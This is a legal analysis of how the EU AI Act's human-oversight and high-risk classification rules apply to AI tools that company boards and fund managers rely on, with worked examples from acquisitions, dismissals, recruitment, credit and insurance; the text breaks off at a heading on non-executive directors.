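# Human oversight under the EU AI Act when a company board or fund manager relies on AI

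## The question and the legal background

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) requires that people be able to oversee AI systems in use, but only those the Act classes as high-risk. It is not always obvious whether a system that company directors rely on is in that class. For example, one board is considering buying a competitor. It uses an AI system to value the competitor, the system recommends bidding up to €400 million, and the board bids. Another board has to cut 60 jobs. It uses an AI system to rank the workforce by past performance and expected contribution, and dismisses the 60 people ranked lowest.

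Both boards used AI to help make a decision with serious consequences. Does EU law require someone to oversee the AI system, and if so, who? Whether the Act requires oversight depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker has in mind. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for deciding whom to dismiss, but not systems for deciding on acquisitions. So the duty applies to the ranking tool and not to the valuation tool, even though the acquisition involves far more money and may eliminate more jobs. Whether the user is a board or a junior manager makes no difference, and how heavily the board relies on the system makes little, apart from an exemption for systems that do only minor or preparatory work.

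This distinction reflects the Act's aim of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. That protection extends to an employee who loses their job because of a faulty ranking, but shareholders whose company overpays for a rival have to rely on company law.

### The AI Act and what counts as AI

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As a regulation, it binds firms directly in every member state without national legislation. The law firm Cooley notes that it also covers firms outside the EU whose AI outputs people use within the Union, so a parent company's board in New York or London cannot assume that the Act does not apply.

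The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. The second level is high-risk systems, which firms may sell and use only under strict requirements, including human oversight. Systems at the third level are subject only to transparency duties (a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine, for instance), and the fourth level covers all other systems. A separate chapter of the Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots.

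An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated under the legislation listed in Annex I, such as the laws on medical devices and toys. Or its intended purpose can appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment and access to essential services. Annex III is nearly always the relevant annex for software that advises directors or fund managers.

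Most AI is on neither list. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act.

The Act's risk levels don't apply to software that falls outside its definition of AI. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs (predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) that can influence its physical or virtual surroundings. The definition requires little autonomy. In the European Commission's reading, a system is autonomous enough if it can produce a recommendation without a person specifying exactly what that recommendation will be. A system that only gives advice can therefore be an AI system.

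The inference requirement excludes more software. The guidelines exclude software that only follows rules written by people, and some of their examples could appear in a board pack. A dashboard that charts total sales, regional averages and trends is not an AI system, because it presents data and does not recommend how to sell more. A forecast that only projects a share's historical average price forward is not an AI system either.

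Suppose the board with 60 jobs to cut has the personnel department rank employees using a formula that awards points for length of service, qualifications and attendance, and a spreadsheet adds up the points. That ranking involves no AI, so the Act does not require anyone to oversee it, however harsh the outcome. If the department instead trains a model on ten years of appraisals, and the model infers which features predict good performance, the ranking comes from an AI system. The line between the two can be hard to draw, because the Commission also counts as AI expert systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded by hand. In its guidelines, it warns against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means.

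### Providers and deployers

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers, and the European Commission's page for *Article 3* includes both definitions. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and uses its own name or trademark when placing the system on the market or putting it into service, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. When a board relies on an AI system, the deployer is normally the company, on whose behalf the directors act.

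These are usually two different firms. A software vendor designs the dismissal-ranking tool so that a person can oversee it, and the company that buys the tool appoints people to do so.

A firm that builds an AI system and uses it itself is both provider and deployer. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that develops a model to rank its own staff and puts it into service is a provider, even if it never sells the model. Once the bank uses the model, it is also a deployer. It therefore has to build in the means of oversight and find people to carry it out. This matters a good deal in practice because large companies and asset managers often build their own analytical tools.

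"Building" can also take very little work. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, gives an example. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system, connects to it through a programming interface, and writes a template that feeds in a job description with a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has not altered the underlying model, but it has become the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

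CERRE finds a related case much harder. A company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Staff in the personnel department still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates. CERRE thinks it is unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. (Its series has support or input from members that include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer.) A similar question could arise in the boardroom if a director uploaded the appraisals of a management team to the company's general assistant and asked who should be dismissed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) restate the rule in Article 25 but do not specify how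 much of this use it takes to change a system's purpose. They leave the detail to separate guidelines, which the Commission is still preparing.

### Governing bodies and degrees of reliance

"Board" means different things in different companies. In a one-tier company, such as an Irish one, a single board of directors is responsible for managing the business and supervising its management. It usually combines executives, who run the company day to day, with non-executives, who monitor them. A German public company has two tiers. Its management board runs the business, while a separate supervisory board appoints the managers, monitors them and can remove them. The management board would decide on the 60 dismissals and negotiate the acquisition, though it might need the supervisory board's consent to complete the acquisition.

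An investment fund often has no staff, and some funds are not legal persons. An external manager, a separate company with its own board, chooses the investments. A fund that is a company also has a board, but that board mostly supervises the manager. When the manager uses an AI system to pick shares, the manager is normally the deployer and the fund is its client. "Governing body" is a convenient term for the people who direct a firm, whatever the local law calls them.

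Governing bodies also rely on AI to very different extents. The Act has no scale for this, but four degrees are worth separating.

| Degree of reliance | In the acquisition | In the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a source of information | The system summarises the target's accounts, and the directors form their own view of the price | The system reports costs by department, and the directors choose the criteria and the names |
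| AI as a recommendation | The system proposes a price, which the directors test and may reject | The system ranks employees, and the directors examine the ranking and change it |
| A decision that the body formally approves | The board votes through the system's figure without testing it | The board signs the list as it arrives |
| A decision taken without the body | The system submits and raises bids within limits the board set months earlier | The system selects people and sends out the notices |

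The Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI draw part of the same distinction by separating recommendations from decisions. Under the guidelines, a recommendation can be a potential decision that people will evaluate, such as a candidate to hire. It becomes a decision, which involves no human intervention, if the firm applies it automatically. Formal approval by a board is hard to classify. Because the directors vote, there is human intervention, and the system's output is formally only a recommendation. But if the directors never evaluate what they are voting on, that output is in substance a decision.

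How much the directors defer to a tool usually does not matter under the AI Act. A tool whose purpose is to rank people for dismissal is high-risk whether the directors debate its list at length or approve it immediately. The exemption for preparatory work might take a system out of the high-risk class, but only for uses near the top of the table. The acquisition tool stays outside that class however much the board defers to it. A board could hand its whole bidding strategy to software without triggering the Act's oversight duty, although its directors might then have to justify that decision under company law.

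### When the duties begin

As of early December 2026, the oversight duty does not yet apply to anyone. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the national authorities and the technical standards that firms would use to show compliance were behind schedule. The European Parliament and Council therefore amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the AI Omnibus), which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

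Under the amended Article 113, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, as CERRE recounts, but the legislators preferred fixed dates, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again, which they may well be. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, counts one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The December 2027 date has held so far. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers of Annex III systems must carry out from then.

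Some of the Act already applies, including the bans and a milder duty on AI literacy. Under that duty, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they work with.

Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from then on. The cut-off used to be 2 August 2026, and the Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026 still give that date, but it is now the date on which Chapter III of the Act applies. Chapter III has several such dates. The law firm Orrick (*EU AI Act Update*, 2026) takes the one for Annex III systems to be 2 December 2027, which is surely what the legislators meant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply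 by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

"Operators" includes deployers, so the rule also benefits firms that only use AI. Suppose a vendor first sells its ranking tool in March 2027 and a company installs it that June. If the design stays the same, neither will owe the Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, for that tool after December 2027. According to the Omnibus's recitals (the explanatory part of the text), the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, and the vendor may keep supplying identical units without new obligations. A company that buys the same unchanged tool in 2029 can therefore argue that it is exempt too.

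How long the exemption lasts for a product depends on what counts as a significant change. The European Commission's page for *Recital 177* of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification" and includes changes of intended purpose as well as of design. On that reading, a company that starts using an old recruitment tool on its existing staff would lose the exemption even if the code stayed the same. The article itself mentions only design, so the point is unsettled, but a compliance plan that relies on the narrower reading would be unwise.

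Updates are the more common problem. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the language model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. A tool sold before December 2027 will often have had no such assessment, so there is no agreed baseline to compare the new version with. Vendors often replace their underlying models, so this question will probably arise for many exempt tools within a year or two of the deadline.

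## How the Act decides that a system is high-risk

The tool that ranks employees for dismissal is high-risk, and the tool that values a takeover target is not, because of a test in Article 6 of the AI Act. For software that advises a governing body, the test comes down to four questions, in this order:

1. Is the software an AI system?
2. Is its intended purpose one of the uses in Annex III?
3. If so, does it perform only a limited task of a kind that Article 6(3) exempts?
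4. If so, does it nevertheless profile people?

If the answer to question 1 or question 2 is no, the Act's oversight duty does not apply. A system with a listed purpose is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption, and a system that profiles people never qualifies. The definition of an AI system excludes plain dashboards and fixed scoring formulas, so most of the difficulty lies in the other three questions.

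Much of the detail on how to answer them comes from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, in separate parts on general principles, Annex I and Annex III. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version as of early December 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to do so by the end of the year. That schedule looks tight, because the Commission wrote in the draft that it would first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November does not mention the guidelines, and the next meeting is due in early March, although the Commission could consult the Board in writing. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, but the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the high-risk rules will probably start from them.

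### Intended purpose and the Annex III list

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales and promotional materials, other statements and technical documentation. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, warns that a description does not protect the provider if it does not match what the system does in practice.

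The provider has to classify the system before selling it or putting it into service. The European Commission points out that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. If a vendor advertises software for ranking staff in a redundancy round, for example, the software is high-risk from the day it reaches the market.

Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
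- employment, workers' management and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

To be high-risk under Annex III, a system must have one of the particular uses listed within these areas. In employment, for example, the list covers recruitment and selection, as well as the management of working relationships, including promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring and some allocation of tasks. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, the Commission includes systems that allocate tasks according to workers' personal traits, but not those that use only neutral factors such as availability or location.

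The list is exhaustive, so an authority cannot treat a system as high-risk just because a lot of money depends on it or because it resembles something on the list. The European Commission reviews the list every year. Under Article 7(1), it can add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. None of these areas covers corporate strategy, so adding acquisitions to the list would require an amendment to the Act.

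The exact wording of an entry can also exclude a system that seems to belong there. The law-enforcement entries cover systems for use by public authorities or on their behalf. In an example from the European Commission, an accounting firm uses an AI system to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk under those entries.

Several other entries apply only to systems that evaluate natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. Credit assessment is the main commercial example. A bank's model that judges companies by their financial statements is not high-risk, as long as the bank does not intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances. The European Commission says this holds even when the owner personally backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. A model intended for both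 companies and individuals is on the list, however small the share of individuals.

In paragraph 73 of the draft, the Commission treats sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity. But in the example that follows, a system scores the owner of a business with no legal personality, and the Commission concludes that the system does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a sole trader's business debts are normally the trader's own. A lender with many such customers would be unwise to rely on the example unless it appears in the final version.

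### Human involvement and linked systems

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, a company can't keep a system out of the high-risk class by having a person in charge of every decision. Data Protection Report summarises the position as "NO human-in-the-loop exemption". The European Commission considers only a system's intended purpose when determining whether it is on the list, and a person's involvement does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk. If oversight also took systems out of that class, a provider could escape the duty by promising to do what the duty requires.

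Human involvement can still matter at the next step, where paragraph 71 of the draft lets a provider cite its type and degree as evidence that the system's own task is only procedural or preparatory, or is only to improve work a person has already finished. The evidence has to concern the task, so adding a requirement that someone approve the output does not help if the output is still a ranking.

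Earlier advice from the German law firm Heuking was more generous. In *AI ACT: Should ChatGPT be classified as High-Risk AI?* (2025), the firm suggested that the exemption could cover ChatGPT when it supports human evaluations, provided the human decision-maker keeps control throughout and reviews the results critically. Under the draft, even constant control would not be enough unless the chatbot's task was also minor, so a company that relied on Heuking's advice has reason to revisit it.

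A company also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission would treat them as a single system (paragraph 75). Suppose a company builds its ranking tool from three modules. One converts old appraisals into a table, another calculates each person's absences, and the last combines the results into a score. The first module might be exempt on its own, but here it is part of a high-risk system.

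The same approach applies to AI agents, which carry out chains of actions and often pass work to one another, if their linked actions together serve a listed purpose. A component can stay outside the high-risk classification only if it is separable and does not structure or feed the outputs that influence the individual decision (paragraph 76).

The draft is slightly inconsistent about agents. In paragraph 90, the Commission denies the exemption to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the combined system must serve a listed purpose. Read literally, this would make a harmless document sorter high-risk merely because an agent operates it. Paragraph 90 may be left over from an earlier draft, since it refers back to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons. Paragraph 75 is more careful and is probably the one to follow.

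### The exemption for limited tasks

Annex III is broad enough to include software that does very little, such as a program that copies details from CVs into a standard form during recruitment. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including where it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission calls this the "filter". To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below follow the draft, and some rely on Data Protection Report's summary of it.

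| Condition | Could be exempt | Would not be exempt |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Extracting details from CVs into a fixed format | Scoring or ranking the CVs |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing a promotion evaluation that a manager has written and flagging wording that may be biased | Checking the manager's decision and proposing a substantially different one |
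| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing officials' finished eligibility checks with earlier ones and reporting differences to a reviewer | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) A preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions and internal guidelines that bear on a type of decision | Recommending how to decide the case |

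Whether a task counts as narrow and procedural depends on whether the system makes a value judgement. Filing documents under "identity" or "travel itinerary" is procedural, but marking them as "useful" or "less useful" is not, because it steers the person who reads them. A system that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications could be exempt. If it instead works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job, it helps decide who can apply, and Data Protection Report notes that it then falls outside the condition.

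The condition on completed human work depends on the word "improve", which the legislators chose over "review". The European Commission infers that the system may refine or verify a result but must not reach a materially different one, and that its changes must not alter anyone's rights or legal or economic position. A system would meet the condition if it corrected the grammar of a dismissal letter, but not if it swapped two names on the list.

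A system that detects patterns may play a larger role. Its comparison with past decisions may lead a person to reopen a finished assessment and even replace it, but the Commission expects a "meaningful and comprehensive" human review, in which the reviewer weighs the discrepancy together with the material behind the original assessment. A reviewer who simply accepts every flag would not meet this standard. To make this review possible, the system has to explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

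A preparatory task must come before the assessment, whereas a procedural one can take place during it. The most important factor is how close the task is to the final decision. A system doing preparatory work may supply general background information, but not a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, because that plays a decisive part in what follows. Most of what vendors sell as decision support therefore does not count as preparatory. In another of its examples, the European Commission finds that none of the four conditions applies to a system that scores job applicants and ranks them for interview.

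A provider cannot rely on a general argument that its system is harmless. According to paragraph 88 of the draft, the four conditions are exhaustive and there is no separate assessment of risk. Law firms disagree on what this means for a system that meets one of the conditions. Data Protection Report concludes that the provider need not assess the risk any further. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) adds that the system must not materially influence the outcome, whichever condition it meets. The draft supports both readings to some extent, because the Commission also wants the conditions interpreted narrowly and in light of that requirement. A cautious provider would check for material influence anyway, because an authority is unlikely to accept that a tool's task is narrow and procedural if the tool regularly changes who gets dismissed.

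### Profiling and the provider's self-assessment

Even a system that meets one of the four conditions loses the exemption if it profiles natural persons. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The European Commission interprets profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. AI processing is always automated, so in practice a provider has to ask whether the system handles personal data and whether it evaluates anyone.

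The ranking tool does both, because it takes each employee's record and predicts how much that employee will contribute. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), systems for recruitment and credit assessment usually profile people in some way. If so, the exemption is of little use in the two areas where businesses most want it. It remains available for tools that handle personal data without evaluating anyone. Sorting people by age or height, for instance, is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or conclusion about them.

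A system can be high-risk because it profiles people other than the subjects of the decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for deviations from a company's past recruitment decisions, which might satisfy condition (c). But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This counts as profiling the recruiters, so the system is high-risk. A system that audits managers' dismissal decisions for consistency could be high-risk for the same reason.

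Profiling removes an exemption for systems already on the Annex III list, but does not by itself make a system high-risk. A retailer's model that profiles customers to predict who will buy garden furniture is not high-risk, because that purpose is not on the list.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, without prior approval from an authority. Before the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must document why the system is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the documentation, evaluate the system and order corrections, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

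The provider's self-assessment also affects the customer, because a valid exemption removes the deployer's duties along with the provider's, including the duty to assign someone to oversee the system. A company that buys a personnel tool sold as exempt is therefore relying on the seller's legal analysis. The European Commission encourages buyers to check the database as part of their due diligence, and they would do well to ask for the assessment too. Osborne Clarke expects some commercial pressure on providers to classify systems accurately, since customers will not buy a system if they disagree with its classification.

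### Is every office chatbot high-risk?

General-purpose assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT are hard to classify by purpose because their makers sell them for almost any use. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission looks at how the provider presents such a system. If the provider's materials describe it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and the system would be high-risk. A provider that advertises its product for recruitment could not avoid this classification by forbidding recruitment in its terms of service.

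By extension, one could argue that every office chatbot is high-risk. Any capable language model can rank CVs or propose names for a redundancy list, and some customers will foreseeably ask it to. DLA Piper points out that many providers explicitly advertise uses in personnel management, recruitment and legal research. In its view, paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes, and the provider can rebut it only with clear exclusions across all its documents. If that is right, a company secretary who uses such an assistant only to tidy board minutes is using a high-risk system, and the company has to find someone to oversee it.

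Lawyers had objected to this line of reasoning before the draft appeared. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance distinguishes between intending a use and not preventing it. A provider that never designed its assistant for recruitment can say that recruitment is a possible use rather than an intended purpose, unless its own documentation refers to such uses. Article 3(12) supports this distinction because it defines purpose by what the provider intends. The Commission also separates intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, but two paragraphs later it treats foreseeability as a sign of purpose.

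Other law firms reach a similar result. Heuking concludes that ChatGPT is not automatically high-risk and that its classification depends on the specific use. ULC Legal contrasts improving the style of a generic email with ranking CVs or recommending that an employee be dismissed.

Article 25(1)(c) provides a further, and perhaps better, objection to the view that broad capability alone makes a system high-risk. It applies when someone changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk, and it expressly covers general-purpose systems. The legislators evidently assumed that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk to begin with. If broad capability were enough, the reference to them would apply to almost nothing.

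CEE Legal Matters notes that the Act's market surveillance rules specifically mention general-purpose systems that can be used for at least one high-risk purpose, and regulators could cite this as a reason to look at what a system can do. But a power to investigate such systems does not make them all high-risk. Paragraph 12 does not do so either, because a provider can avoid its effect by setting consistent limits on use. Classification will more likely vary from product to product. An assistant whose maker advertises it for screening candidates may well be high-risk for every customer, while one whose maker excludes such uses in its contracts, marketing and examples should not be. Many products will fall between the two, and their classification will depend heavily on the final wording of paragraph 12.

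The draft's general principles also do not settle what happens when a provider bans a high-risk use but makes exceptions for some customers. CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI bars customers from screening CVs with ChatGPT but lets a few valuable clients do so. The whole product might then be high-risk, or only the version those clients use. The second answer seems more proportionate.

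### When the user becomes the provider

If a company uses its general assistant to rank staff for dismissal, the system is high-risk whatever the vendor intended. Who is responsible for its design depends on the vendor's materials. If they include personnel uses, the vendor is the provider and the company is only a deployer. If they properly exclude those uses, the company has changed the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25(1)(c).

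DLA Piper says that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose. This is imprecise, since Article 3(12) refers to the provider's intention, but it captures the effect of Article 25. Once the user has become the provider, the user's intention counts.

A provider's duties are considerable. Data Protection Report lists the main ones: assess and reduce the system's specific risks, write detailed technical documentation, have the system's conformity assessed, affix the CE mark and register the system. Under the Act, this work is meant to take place throughout development. A company that has only typed instructions into someone else's chatbot has no development process to document and may know little about how the underlying model works. The original vendor must normally cooperate and supply information, but under Article 25(2) it need not hand over documentation if it clearly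 specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Few companies could comply in these circumstances, so for most of them Article 25(1)(c) is in practice a reason not to use a general chatbot this way.

A company might also become a provider without noticing. CERRE's doubts about how much ad hoc use changes a system's purpose apply here. A harder question, raised in CEE Legal Matters, is whether one employee who screens CVs with Copilot, against the vendor's policy and without management's knowledge, makes the whole company a provider. A rejected candidate might discover what happened through a request for their personal data. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb", and the fine for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

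The risk is real, but the phrase probably overstates it for companies that take precautions. A company that forbids a use and enforces the ban can argue that an employee who ignored it was not using the system under the company's authority, though no court has ruled on this. Data Protection Report advises companies to adopt a policy against such uses and, ideally, technical controls. It also warns that a company can become a provider by building an agent for a listed purpose, such as sifting CVs or managing performance. A policy that covers only staff would not apply to a director who uses AI without authorisation.

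### The general principle that Parliament proposed

The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament had instead proposed an Article 4a with six principles for all AI systems, beginning with "human agency and oversight". Everyone with obligations under the Act would have had to make their best efforts to develop and use AI so that people could appropriately control and oversee it. The principle would have applied to high-risk systems through the Act's detailed requirements, and to all other systems without those requirements.

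Article 4a would therefore have covered the board that let an AI system set its €400 million bid. It might not have required much of the board, because "best efforts" is a soft standard and the proposal did not require companies to name an overseer for systems outside the high-risk class. But directors would have needed some explanation of how they kept control of the system.

The negotiators dropped Article 4a before the Act became law. Its principles survive only in Recital 27, which cites voluntary ethics guidelines from 2019 and encourages developers to take them into account. (The Commission's 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus reused the number 4a for an unrelated provision on processing sensitive data to detect bias.) The omission makes it harder to argue that the Act contains an unwritten duty to oversee every AI system, because the dropped article would have created that duty.

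## Which company board decisions are covered

The Act imposes no general duty to oversee AI, so a company has to separately classify each system its board relies on. The table shows the likely result for eleven board decisions, assuming the software is an AI system, its provider intends it for that decision, and it does more than the minor tasks that Article 6(3) exempts.

| What the board uses the AI system for | Annex III point | Result | Reason |
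|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing or pricing a merger target | None | Outside | No entry concerns acquisitions |
| Setting strategy | None | Outside | No entry concerns business planning |
| Allocating capital | None | Outside | The system compares projects, not people |
| Assessing a corporate borrower | None | Outside | Point 5(b) applies only to natural persons |
| Ranking candidates for an executive post | 4(a) | High-risk | The system evaluates candidates |
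| Scoring employees for dismissal, promotion or pay | 4(b) | High-risk | The system evaluates employees and affects their contracts |
| Approving a consumer-lending model | 5(b) | High-risk | The model evaluates individuals' creditworthiness |
| Approving a pricing model for life or health insurance | 5(c) | High-risk | The model sets premiums for individuals |
| Choosing a non-executive director | 4(a) | Probably high-risk | "Selection" extends beyond employees |
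| Closing a site | Possibly 4(b) | Probably outside | The system ranks sites, not people |
| Reading a summary of a high-risk system's outputs | Depends on the content | Usually outside | Totals do not feed decisions about individuals |

The last three results are the least certain, because the Commission's draft guidelines do not deal with those situations directly.

### Mergers, strategy and capital

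artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the full list of high-risk uses, which has no entry for mergers, business strategy or capital allocation. A few entries sound closer to these decisions than they are. Point 2, for example, covers AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. If a power company's board uses AI to choose between a new substation and a wind farm, the system compares investments and has no safety function in running the grid, so point 2 does not apply.

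A merger also leads to decisions about people, and those can be on the list. Suppose the board's €400 million bid succeeds and the merged company has two finance departments. An AI system that scores the staff of both and proposes who should stay is high-risk under point 4(b). If a vendor sold the valuation and the staff scoring as a single system, the whole system would be high-risk, because one listed purpose is enough. For credit scores, the European Commission would check a mixed system against the Act's requirements only for its high-risk purpose. If the same approach applies here, which seems sensible, the Act requires human oversight of the staff scores but not of the valuation.

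Boards also hire outside advisers. The Commission does not consider a system that compares tenders high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one, but it does if the system in effect evaluates the person instead of the proposal. The draft also treats as high-risk a system that ranks a company's self-employed external lawyers by response time and by ratings from its in-house counsel. A system that ranks only law firms would probably not be high-risk, since it evaluates businesses rather than individuals.

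### Executives and employees

Point 4(a) covers AI systems for the "recruitment or selection of natural persons", with no exception for senior posts. In the draft, recruitment begins when a company or its agent searches a database for potential candidates or approaches them informally, which is how companies often find executives. Evaluating a candidate means any assessment of suitability, merit or potential, and the assessment need only appreciably influence the decision. An AI system that ranks five candidates for finance director is therefore high-risk even if the board interviews all five and appoints the one ranked fourth.

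Often an executive search firm runs the system and the board sees only a shortlist. The search firm is normally the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission describes a similar arrangement in consumer credit, where a credit agency produces a score and a lender acts on it. That system is high-risk even though the deployer and the decision-maker are different firms. So a board can rely on a high-risk system's output without its company having the deployer's duties, but it would be wise to ask the search firm who oversees the system.

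Some recruitment tools do too little to be high-risk. The Commission would exempt a system that checks candidates' professional qualifications against an official register, one that organises their CVs in a searchable database, and one that only schedules interviews.

Point 4(b) applies once someone works for the company. It covers systems for:

- making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, or promotion or termination
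- allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour

The tool that ranks employees for dismissal falls under the first of these because the Commission counts redundancy as termination. It also falls under the third because it evaluates performance. A succession-planning tool that ranks internal candidates for chief executive is high-risk too. The Commission treats a failure to promote someone as a decision, so the executives the tool leaves off the list also have an interest in how it works.

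Pay is one of the terms of a working relationship. A remuneration committee (the directors who set executives' pay) would therefore be using a high-risk system if the system scored each executive against annual targets and proposed a bonus. A tool that only reports what comparable companies pay their finance directors might qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, because it supplies general background. It would probably lose that exemption if it also recommended a salary for the company's own finance director.

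The draft also leaves some monitoring of staff outside point 4(b). For example, a bank's board may receive reports from an AI system that logs transactions as market abuse rules require. The system is not high-risk if the bank uses it only for that logging and not to evaluate its traders.

### Consumer credit and insurance

A bank's board usually approves a lending policy, and perhaps the model that scores applicants, rather than individual consumer loans. The model is high-risk under point 5(b) because of how it will affect applicants, regardless of how closely the board studied it.

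Banks use many other models in connection with lending, and the European Commission considers several of them to be outside point 5(b):

- a model that sets interest rates from an existing credit score, unless one integrated system does both the scoring and the pricing
- a model used only to calculate how much capital the bank must hold
- a model that monitors loans after the bank has granted them
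- a model whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud

The Commission also treats mortgages, ordinary loans and credit-card limits as essential services, but not premium credit cards, margin trading (borrowing against securities) or loans for leisure and travel. On this view, a model that scores applicants only for travel loans is not high-risk. The Commission bases this distinction on a recital and on the heading of point 5, which refers to "essential private services". But point 5(b) itself covers any evaluation of a natural person's creditworthiness, and its only exception is for detecting financial fraud. A court might not accept the Commission's narrower reading, so a board that approves a travel-loan model on this basis is taking a legal risk.

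A significant change in an older system's design ends its transitional exemption from the AI Act. The Commission would judge whether a change is significant by looking to the banking rules on material changes to the internal models that banks use to calculate capital. A board that approves a new version of its scoring model in 2028 may therefore end the model's exemption.

Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance, and the Commission thinks either activity is enough to bring a system within it. In one of its examples, a system predicts the annual medical costs of a risk group and calculates the premium its members will pay. That system is high-risk even though it makes no separate prediction for each member. A system might instead help design a new life insurance product by finding groups of customers whom existing policies serve badly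 and suggesting features or pricing models for them. That system is not high-risk if it assesses no individual. An insurer's board might consider the outputs of both systems at the same meeting.

The Commission reads "life and health insurance" to include private long-term care insurance, policies that repay a loan if the borrower dies, and personal pension products that can significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age. Car insurance, home insurance and insurance-based investment products are not covered. Systems that handle claims are also not covered, even though a wrongly rejected claim can harm a policyholder as much as a high premium.

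### Non-executive directors

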